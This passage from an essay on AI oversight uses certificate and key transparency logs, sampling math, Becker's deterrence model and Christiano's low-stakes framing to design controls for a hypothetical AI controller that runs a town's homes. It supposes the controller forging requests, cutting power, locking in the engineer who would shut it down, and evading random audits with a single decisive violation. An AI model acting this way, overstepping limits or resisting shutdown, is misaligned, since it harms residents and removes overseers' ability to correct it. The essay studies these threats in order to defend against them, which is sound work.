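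Sunlight, Valsorda's software for static logs, holds new submissions until the next update, which happens every second (*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*). It adds each certificate before returning a promise to include it, so *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) puts the effective merge delay at zero. After testing Sunlight for a year, Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, decided to close its older logs, and *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set the shutdown for February 28, 2026. Valsorda's keyserver also has a one-second interval between checkpoints.

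Messaging apps collect key changes into larger batches. WhatsApp (2023) published a batch every five minutes, and *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) later gave an interval of 30 seconds. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports a batch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys. Frequent publication keeps the batches small but leaves less room for outages, and an outage can also delay checking. When WhatsApp's log failed to publish on time, the waiting updates piled up and the proofs grew to six times their usual size, which slowed Cloudflare's checks.

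### From the checkpoint to a monitor

A monitor can fall much further behind than a log. In December 2024, *Backlog on monitored logs* (Goessens, 2024) reported that some certificates were taking a week or more to appear on crt.sh, a free search site that the certificate authority Sectigo runs. Sectigo replied in January that its systems had been having problems since October 30 and still had 760 million entries to read. The backlog was shrinking by about a million entries an hour, so clearing it would have taken 32 days, but further faults prolonged it until about the end of April 2025. Anyone who relied on crt.sh alone during those six months could have waited far longer for an entry than the merge delay allowed.

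Auditors of key directories can also check an update some time after receiving it. *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* (Meunier and Galicer) describes how Cloudflare's auditor for WhatsApp signs a timestamp when it receives a new version of the directory. A separate program later checks that the new version extends the old one correctly, because that check takes much more computing.

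Signal introduced a similar system in August 2026. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that audits it, explains that the app accepts a checkpoint only if all three auditors have endorsed its history within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for up to a week before users saw a warning.

Gossip might expose a split view sooner. *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) proposes attaching a short summary of the directory to some ordinary encrypted messages. In a simulation of 12,000 users, this produced evidence of a targeted split view in about five minutes, although only 20% of users took part and about 5% of messages carried a summary. The town cannot count on this speed if the controller can hold messages back, so it would be better for Household B's phone to require cosignatures from the past minute.

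### Recognizing a bad entry

Past cases suggest that the fourth part is usually the longest. On September 14, 2015, at about 19:20 GMT, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a draft certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it through the logs and that it came from an internal Symantec test. Google had no reason to believe users were at risk.

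The certificate was valid for only one day. Dowling and colleagues say that Google detected the problem by September 17 and that immediate revocation limited the exposure to three days. If Google found the certificate on the 17th, it had already expired, and revoking it did not shorten the time it could be used. With a merge delay of 24 hours, such a certificate could even expire before it had to appear in the logs.

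In early 2016, Facebook's monitoring program detected two certificates for several fb.com subdomains within an hour of their issue, according to The Hacker News (2016). A hosting company had ordered them with permission from another Facebook team, which had not told the security team. The investigation took a few hours, and most of the delay went into finding out who had approved the order. Facebook had the certificates revoked before anyone used them on its live servers.

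*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes an attacker who obtained several certificates from Let's Encrypt and used them to intercept users' connections to jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service. The interception came to light only because one of these certificates expired and the attacker did not replace it. According to a summary quoted in the forum thread *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, the interception was confirmed to have lasted 90 days and may have lasted six months. Let's Encrypt submits the certificates it issues to public logs, so a monitor watching for the service's name could have alerted its operators much earlier.

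| Case | Time until someone noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2016 | Within an hour | Facebook's own monitor |
| Symantec, 2015 | At most three days | Google's use of the logs |
| DigiNotar, 2011 (before public logs) | 49 days from the first rogue certificate | A public post |
| jabber.ru, 2023 | 90 days confirmed, perhaps six months | An expired certificate |
| 1.1.1.1, the certificate from May 2025 | More than three months | A post on a discussion site |

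A full 24-hour merge delay would account for only about 1% of the time to detection in either of the last two cases. Both took longer to surface than the DigiNotar breach, which happened before public logs existed. Facebook was faster because it had a program looking for its own names. These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so they may make detection look faster than it is.

Certificates expire. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, notes that their maximum lifetime will fall to 47 days by March 2029, which will limit the damage from a wrongly issued certificate that nobody notices. The power cut in entry 5 has no end time, so it would last until someone reversed it.

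The fifth part also depends on people. Facebook's monitor could not revoke a certificate, so the company had to ask the issuing authority or the browser makers to do it. Chrome's monitor checks certificate logs almost in real time, but according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), its engineers aim to respond within 24 hours and review open incidents weekly. That is reasonable for a faulty log, since websites can use other logs, but household B may need its power back within minutes.

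### What random checks would miss

If readers can't check every entry, they could check a random sample. Suppose they check a share *q* of the entries, and *v* entries are violations. They miss any one violation with probability 1 − *q*, so they miss all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*v*. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*v*

| Violations | 0.01% checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
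|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

The first column uses Chrome's audit rate of one in 10,000 connections. At a rate of 1%, a controller that broke the rule once a day would commit an average of 100 violations over more than three months before readers caught one.

If readers check a random 1% of the log's entries, a controller that breaks the rule only once has a 99% chance of escaping detection. That one violation could be locking the only engineer able to shut it down inside her house on the morning she planned to do so. To have a 95% chance of catching a single violation, readers would have to check 95% of the entries. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against habitual violations but very weak evidence against a single important one.

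The formula also assumes that readers recognize every violation they check. If they recognize only half, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of a hundred violations drops from 63% to 39%.

Sampling households instead of entries creates another problem, because it would rarely expose a controller that targeted one home. If an auditor telephones a random 1% of households and all hundred violations happened at household B, the auditor would find any of them only by calling B, which has a 1% chance.

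A program can check every entry for a valid request, so finding entry 5 would not depend on luck. But every household would have to review its own entries to be sure of catching a single forged request.

### Entry 5 and the speed of harm

If the breaker, the witnesses and B's phone all work as described, the delay for entry 5 would be short. It would be longer if the controller had stolen B's key and forged a request for the power cut:

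| Part of the delay | Entry 5, with no request | A power cut with a forged request |
|---|---|---|
| Action to entry | None, because the entry comes first | None |
| Entry to checkpoint | None, for the same reason | None |
| Checkpoint to monitor | About a minute | About a minute |
| Monitor to alarm | Less than a second | Up to a week, if B reviews its requests weekly |
| Alarm to someone who can act | Minutes if a neighbor can help, up to a day if B has to wait for an engineer | The same |

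For entry 5, the last part accounts for most of the delay, because a program can detect that the entry cites no request. For the forged request, most of the delay would probably be the wait for B's review. B could avoid this wait by reading notices of new requests as they arrive. If the controller filed the forged request on Monday for a power cut on Tuesday, B might learn of it the day before the cut.

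A minute or two is fast enough to prevent some harms but not others. If a ventilator has no battery, a power cut can kill its user within minutes, and an alarm helps only if someone nearby can respond immediately. Food in a refrigerator usually lasts a few hours, so a neighbor who restores the power that afternoon could save it. In a hard frost, the pipes in an unheated house might last until the next day. A 24-hour response would be too late for the ventilator user and the food, and possibly for the pipes.

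The alarm may also fail to reach B. The power cut would switch off B's home router, so the phone would need a mobile connection, which the controller might also run. The phone could treat the lack of a recent checkpoint as a warning, but B might sleep through it at three in the morning. The town could send the same alarm to a neighbor or to an emergency service that is staffed at all hours.

Changes to medicine are different because B may not notice them, so the log may be the first sign that the controller has changed the dose on B's pump. A large overdose of insulin can cause permanent harm within hours, so the phone would have to wake someone as soon as it found an entry outside the range B had approved. A dose 5% too low might take weeks to do harm, depending on the medicine, and even a weekly check could catch it in time. But if the pump falsely reported the dose B had requested, the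 phone would find no mismatch in the log and raise no alarm.

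## Why detecting a violation differs from preventing it

An alarm that comes too late for household B could still protect other households if the controller left them alone because it expected the town to catch it. The computer scientist Butler Lampson would base most of computer security on this kind of deterrence. *Usable Security* (Lampson, 2009) points out that burglars stay out of houses because even a small chance of jail makes burglary not worthwhile, rather than because of locks. Banks likewise depend on being able to reverse transactions. The paper concludes that a system can allow a great deal without checking first, provided it keeps good records and deals only with parties it can punish. *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013) calls access control, which means checking permission before an action, a failure and would keep only a coarse version of it.

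For the town, this argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody notices the violation.
2. They can prove that the controller did it.
3. Someone can make the controller pay for it.
4. The prospect of paying changes what the controller does.
5. The town can undo or bear the harm from violations that still happen.

### How large the penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker worked out when a threat of punishment should succeed. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. The expected utility of an offense is

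EU = *p* · U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · U(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the gain, *f* is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, *p* is the probability of conviction, and U converts sums of money into utility. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this comes to *Y* − *pf*. If obeying the law brings in nothing, the threat works when

*p* × *f* > *Y*

Becker's *p* is the share of offenses that end in a conviction, so it combines the first three premises. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the controller gains 10 from cutting B's power and loses 1,000 from a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown deters the controller if *p* is above 1%. If the town has a 95% chance of noticing the power cut, an 80% chance of then proving who did it and a 50% chance of then carrying out a shutdown, *p* is 38%. The expected penalty is 380, far more than the gain of 10.

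Deterrence is weakest against violations that disable the people who enforce the rule. Suppose the controller instead locks in the engineer who would carry out the shutdown. The town notices and proves this just as easily, but its chance of managing a shutdown falls to 1%. The expected penalty falls to 7.6, so the controller would gain from the violation even if it were worth no more than the power cut, and it would probably be worth much more.

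A harsher penalty could make up for a low chance of conviction. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government could save money on police by convicting very few of them and punishing those few very severely. The town cannot raise the penalty much, because a permanent shutdown is probably the worst it can impose. Becker also notes that juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are harsh. A town that depends on the controller for heat and medicine would be similarly reluctant to shut it down over one power cut, and the controller would predict this.

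People with experience in the courts commonly say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model, that is true only of offenders who like taking risks. Nobody could be sure whether the controller likes taking risks, but the town cannot raise the penalty much, so it would have to raise the probability of punishment anyway.

### Noticing the violation and proving who did it

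A violation can be publicly visible and still go unnoticed. In April 2025, the Indian certificate authority eMudhra generated new signing keys and used an in-house script to move them between two types of secure hardware. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* (2026), one line of the script cut some private keys down to a number below 256, so anyone could find them by trying every possibility. The certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits before an outsider reported the flaw in October 2026. Nobody had looked closely enough at the available evidence, as was also the case with the certificates for 1.1.1.1, which Cloudflare admitted it should have caught earlier.

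Proof depends on signatures, and some widely used ones may be less secure than engineers thought. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move immediately to cryptography that resists quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) examines the agency's list of algorithms to look for. The list includes Ed25519, a common type of signature, and all standard elliptic curves except the larger ones. It does not include RSA, an older method. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed.

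Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that this is not in the guidance, and that the agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda's reading fits the details of the list well but is still an inference.

If it is right, and the town used such curves, a controller with the same attack could work out B's private key from B's public key and forge a request for the power cut without touching B's phone. Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA, a newer type of signature, and warns that a system is secure only once it no longer accepts any vulnerable key. A breaker that accepted both old and new signatures would still be open to forgery.

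Some breakers might be too old to update. For government systems that cannot be fixed at once, the NSA advises isolation and monitoring, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. There is also some doubt about ML-DSA. Days before the advisory, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematical structures ML-DSA is based on. The attack has no practical effect today, and the government's guidance still recommends ML-DSA, but a controller might find a stronger attack.

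### Who could punish the controller

Browser makers can put a certificate authority out of business. A researcher reported eMudhra's weak keys on the evening of October 17, 2026. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight affected certificates within hours, Apple blocked them on October 19, and Microsoft on October 20, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*. By mid-November, eMudhra was leaving the business of issuing certificates for public websites.

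The browser makers had several advantages: an authority's certificates are worthless to customers if browsers reject them, the authority cannot stop a browser from updating itself, and websites can buy certificates from a competitor. Even so, the penalty did not take effect everywhere at once. iTnews reports that command-line tools on Apple computers kept trusting the bad certificates until Apple updated the operating system. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) cites Valsorda's warning that cleaning up could be harder than after Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software disclosed in 2014.

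The town's breakers could reject the controller's commands much as browsers reject certificates, but then somebody else would have to run the power supply. Becker distinguishes punishments by the losses they impose on everyone else. A fine causes society almost no loss, since somebody receives the money, whereas prison causes society a greater loss than the prisoner suffers. Shutting down the controller would be more like prison, and it's hard to think of a penalty that would work like a fine.

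Milder penalties would be easier to carry out. Google and Mozilla let eMudhra's older certificates run until they expired, which spared the websites that used them, while Microsoft chose to remove all the company's remaining root certificates. Similarly, the town could stop the controller from running the power supply but let it keep running the heating. The town would need people who can operate the switches by hand, and it should rehearse this regularly, because the threat would not be credible if the town had never managed a day without the controller.

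A controller stronger than its overseers might also prevent the penalty, whereas certificate authorities have little power to stop Google or Apple from penalizing them. The controller could lock the engineer's door, persuade the town council that the evidence was false, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to act against it.

### Whether a penalty would change anything

The threat of a penalty does not prevent accidents. Nobody at eMudhra decided to issue weak keys, so the prospect of losing the business could at most have made the staff test their script more carefully. If a software fault caused entry 5, the threat of a penalty would not have prevented it either.

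When the controller does choose its actions, the effect of a penalty depends on what it wants. If it doesn't mind being shut down, *f* is zero, however drastic a shutdown looks to people. If it minds very much, the threat may stop ordinary violations but also gives it a strong motive to disable whoever could shut it down. The town would have to guess which case applies, and evidence from human offenders would not help much.

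Whether detection is enough also depends on the scale of the abuse. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015), which discusses how to give authorities lawful access to private communications, argues that preventing abuse by the authorities is unnecessary because "merely detecting" it deters mass surveillance. This is plausible because mass surveillance involves so many separate acts that even occasional checks would find some of them. The argument is much weaker for a single, carefully chosen violation, because random checks would almost certainly miss it and the controller might not need to commit another.

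### Low stakes and high stakes

The last premise, that the town can undo or bear the harm, holds only for some interventions. It holds in low-stakes situations, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) as those where people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and only its average behavior over a long time matters. People can then correct the AI by retraining it on its mistakes before anything irreversible happens.

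Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, *ρ*, is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, assuming that the AI behaves well afterward. The second, *k*, is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, within a constant multiple of

*ρ* · *k* · √*T*

where *T* is the total number of decisions. Running the AI 100 times longer raises this bound only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Christiano can derive the bound only for a simple class of learning problems but expects something similar for neural networks. It is useful only if *ρk*, the total damage the AI can do before correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

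The town's controller makes about 220,000 interventions a day. If the town needs a day to correct it, and the most harm any intervention can do is waste ten cents' worth of electricity, *ρk* is $22,000, which the town could afford to lose. But if a single intervention can stop a ventilator, *ρ* is a person's life, and the town cannot respond fast enough to make the stakes low.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that people have time to respond to a violation before it does serious harm. A ventilator with a battery gives people hours to respond. A mechanical stop on a medical pump limits how much it can deliver, whatever the controller commands, and a cap on commands per hour limits how many mistakes the controller can make before anyone reacts. These measures are all forms of prevention, so correcting the controller after a violation works best where something has already limited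 the damage.

Low stakes also require that the AI can't quickly corrupt the process that corrects it or take control from people. A very capable controller again threatens this assumption. Christiano also cautions that harm can build up through many small steps that people do not understand. For example, the controller might offer a free breaker of its own design to one household after another. Each installation would have a signed request and do no damage, but after a few years nobody would have an independent breaker.

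### What detection is good for without deterrence

The log would be worth keeping even if no penalty could influence the controller. Household B can use the opening of entry 5 to show an insurer or a court what happened. If the cause was a fault, engineers can search for the same command in other households' entries and repair the damage there before anyone complains.

Investigators would need more than a list of actions to find out why the controller acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines auditability as the ability of authorized parties to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. It also calls for developers to record an agent's reasoning, including rejected plans. Such a record could help an engineer find a fault quickly. But the controller would write it, so it would be poor evidence of the controller's motives.

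After the eMudhra case, people could also search the certificate logs for signs that someone had used the weak keys. Mint reports that none had turned up, but adds that this does not rule out every kind of misuse, since some software accepts certificates that nobody has logged.

Small violations can also give early warning of larger ones. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, by default, after a pattern of failures over the previous year. Chrome's policy requires an authority to provide users with more value than risk, so Google did not have to prove that either company meant harm. The town could adopt the same standard. If the controller turned down the heating in one house without a request, the harm would be slight, but the town would learn that the controller does not reliably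 follow the request rule. Such warnings work for faults and gradual changes in behavior, but not for a controller that planned a single decisive violation and followed the rule until then.

### A breaker that checks requests

The breakers described so far only require proof that the controller has logged a command, so they would have carried out entry 5. A stricter breaker would also check that a valid request covers the command, as Racioppi's proxy does, and refuse it otherwise. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends a similar step for its invented firm, where the mail gateway should check for a grant before delivering an email. The gateway would then have blocked the email to the press address, and nobody would have had to argue about what the click in the chat window meant.

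This kind of prevention doesn't depend on the last three premises. It works even if nobody can punish the controller, the controller doesn't care about punishment, or nobody can undo the harm.

A strict breaker also blocks help. Suppose a resident of household D collapses behind a locked door. The controller could let the ambulance crew in, but the resident cannot sign a request and did not sign one in advance, so the lock stays closed, as designed. A log without such a lock would have let the controller open the door and give its reasons afterward.

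Lampson doubts that people put up with strict security for long. It gets in the way of other things they want, so tight rules lead first to paralysis and then to weak security that nobody complains about until there is a crisis. If even one person died behind a door that the controller was not allowed to open, many households would probably sign a standing request for "any emergency", which would let the controller do almost anything.

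Lampson also observes that prevention is never perfect, because complicated systems have bugs and people set them up wrongly. A strict breaker would accept a forged request and could not stop a command that bypassed it, so the town would still need the log to detect both. The log should also record refused commands. If B's breaker had refused the power cut, B's lights would have stayed on and the record of the attempt would have been as clear a warning as entry 5.

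### Consent beforehand and a record afterward

Google Cloud, which stores data for other companies, sells both kinds of protection. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes a log that customers can use to see, afterward, when Google's own staff looked at their data. Each entry gives the data affected, the action, the time and the reason, along with the employee's location, employer and type of job.

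Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes the stricter option, in which Google's staff get access only after an administrator at the customer's company approves a signed request. The customer can revoke an active approval. A customer must turn on Access Transparency before Access Approval, so consent supplements the record.

| | Access Transparency | Access Approval |
|---|---|---|
| When the customer can act | After the access | Before the access |
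| If the customer does not respond | The access has already happened | Google's staff wait, except in some emergencies |
| What it is like in the town | A log of interventions | A breaker that checks requests |

The exceptions matter more for the town than the rules do. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the log leaves out any access that the law forbids Google to disclose, as well as access by Google's standard automated systems. For those systems, Google instead checks that the program came from code that several parties had reviewed. That may be reasonable for a backup program that does the same thing every night. But the town's controller is an automated system, so the same exception would leave the log empty. Reviewing its code would be a poor substitute, because nobody can read a capable AI system's program and predict what it will do.

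Access Approval also has an exception for emergencies. During an urgent outage, the system may approve a request without waiting for the customer, and it marks the request as "auto approved" in the record. Engineers call this break-glass access, after the pane over a fire alarm, which anyone can smash but which stays visibly broken afterward. Google turns off automatic approval for customers with certain stricter controls, mainly in Europe. Those customers accept that a repair may have to wait until they respond.

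Break-glass access would solve the problem of household D's locked door, but it depends on who is allowed to use it. At Google Cloud, the company that wants access also decides whether the outage is urgent. The town should give this authority to people, not to the controller. An ambulance crew could carry a key that opens any door once, sounds a loud alarm and creates a log entry clearly different from that of an ordinary request.

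### A power that leaves evidence

Another approach lets the holder of a power use it freely but makes secret use impossible. Ryan (2017) begins *Making Decryption Accountable* with an arrangement from his teenage years. When he went out for the evening, he left his parents a sealed envelope containing a note of where he was going. They could open it if he didn't come home. If he returned on time, he could see that they had not opened it.

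Someone with a copy of an encrypted file and its key can decrypt it without leaving a trace. Ryan therefore puts the key inside a hardware device that never releases it. Like the town's breakers, the device stores the last root hash it received from a public log. It decrypts a file only after it receives an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from that root.

*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a working system built by a team that includes Ryan. With 300,000 log entries, slightly more than the town's log gains in a day, the system took about 5.5 milliseconds to decrypt and could identify a dishonest user of the key within 69 milliseconds, so speed would not be an obstacle for a breaker.

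Ryan recognized that the device and the public might see different versions of the log. The device may be unable to take part reliably in gossip, so anyone can instead send it a fresh, unpredictable value, such as a hash of random numbers chosen by the users. The device signs this value together with the root it currently remembers. Household B's phone could send its breaker a random number every few minutes and compare the root in the answer with the phone's own. The controller could only block the answer, in which case Ryan advises assuming that the agreement has broken down.

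The device gives much stronger support to the first premise of the deterrence argument but doesn't affect the others. It would decrypt a message whether the reason was good or bad. Ryan says a separate layer of access control has to set the rules about who may decrypt and when. He suggests having an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect make the device, an arrangement that would also suit the town's breakers.

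### Log first, act later

The town could also use the log before the harm happens. For serious actions, a breaker would wait for a fixed time after the controller had logged the command, and B could cancel the command during the wait. Suppose the controller has forged B's signature on a request for a power cut:

1. The controller writes an entry for the power cut that it intends to make, and the witnesses cosign a checkpoint that covers it.
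2. B's breaker checks the proof, the cosignatures and the request, all of which are valid, and starts a 24-hour timer.
3. The breaker notifies B's phone and turns on a warning light.
4. B sees that it never made this request and presses a button on the breaker.
5. The breaker discards the command and reports the veto to the log.

If B does nothing, the breaker cuts the power when the timer runs out. The cosignatures in step 1 guard against a split view.

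The waiting period must be long enough for B to read the notice and respond, but short enough that the action is still useful. A day is fine for planned repairs but too long for unlocking a door to a visitor, so each kind of action needs its own period. B could choose these periods. An increase should take effect immediately, but a reduction should take effect only after the old period has passed, so that B has time to veto it. Otherwise the controller could forge a request to reduce the period to zero and cut the power a second later.

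Waiting helps with some harms much more than others:

| Situation | Effect of a waiting period |
|---|---|
| Power cut with a forged request | Prevents it, if B reads the notice in time |
| Wrong change to a medical pump | Prevents it, but also delays a correct change that is urgent |
| Gas leak at night | None; the valve has to close at once, so C needs a standing request |
| Many cars charging at the same hour | Could prevent a blackout, if households let the electricity company see planned actions |
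| Command over a hidden second wire | None, because no breaker is there to wait |
| Request that the controller ignores | None, because there is no action to cancel |

Actions that nobody requested need a different rule. If B's silence counted as permission, the controller could propose a power cut whenever B was on vacation. The cut would still be uninvited under the five conditions, because nobody signed anything. So the breaker should immediately reject any command that lacks a signed request and let the controller ask B to sign one.

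The veto also has to work without the controller's help. The breaker should count the hours on its own clock, because a controller that could set the clock could end the wait early. B should be able to veto by pressing a button on the breaker, because the controller might block a message from B's phone. The breaker should start the timer only after B confirms receiving the notice, since B's silence doesn't show consent if the notice never arrived. B should also confirm by pressing the button, because a controller that had forged B's signature on the request could forge it on the confirmation.

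Some people cannot use their veto themselves. A patient at home might name a daughter or a nurse who can press a second button. This gives the helper some power over the patient's home, so the second button should only postpone an action until someone has spoken to the patient. The controller might also wear people down with constant proposals. Limiting how many actions can be pending at once would make this harder.

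Unlike a threat of punishment, the veto works regardless of the controller's goals or whether the town can deter it. It requires a breaker that follows the household's commands over the controller's, so someone other than the controller must build and maintain it. If the controller could override the button, the log would give B only a day's notice of the power cut, though that might be enough time to borrow a generator.
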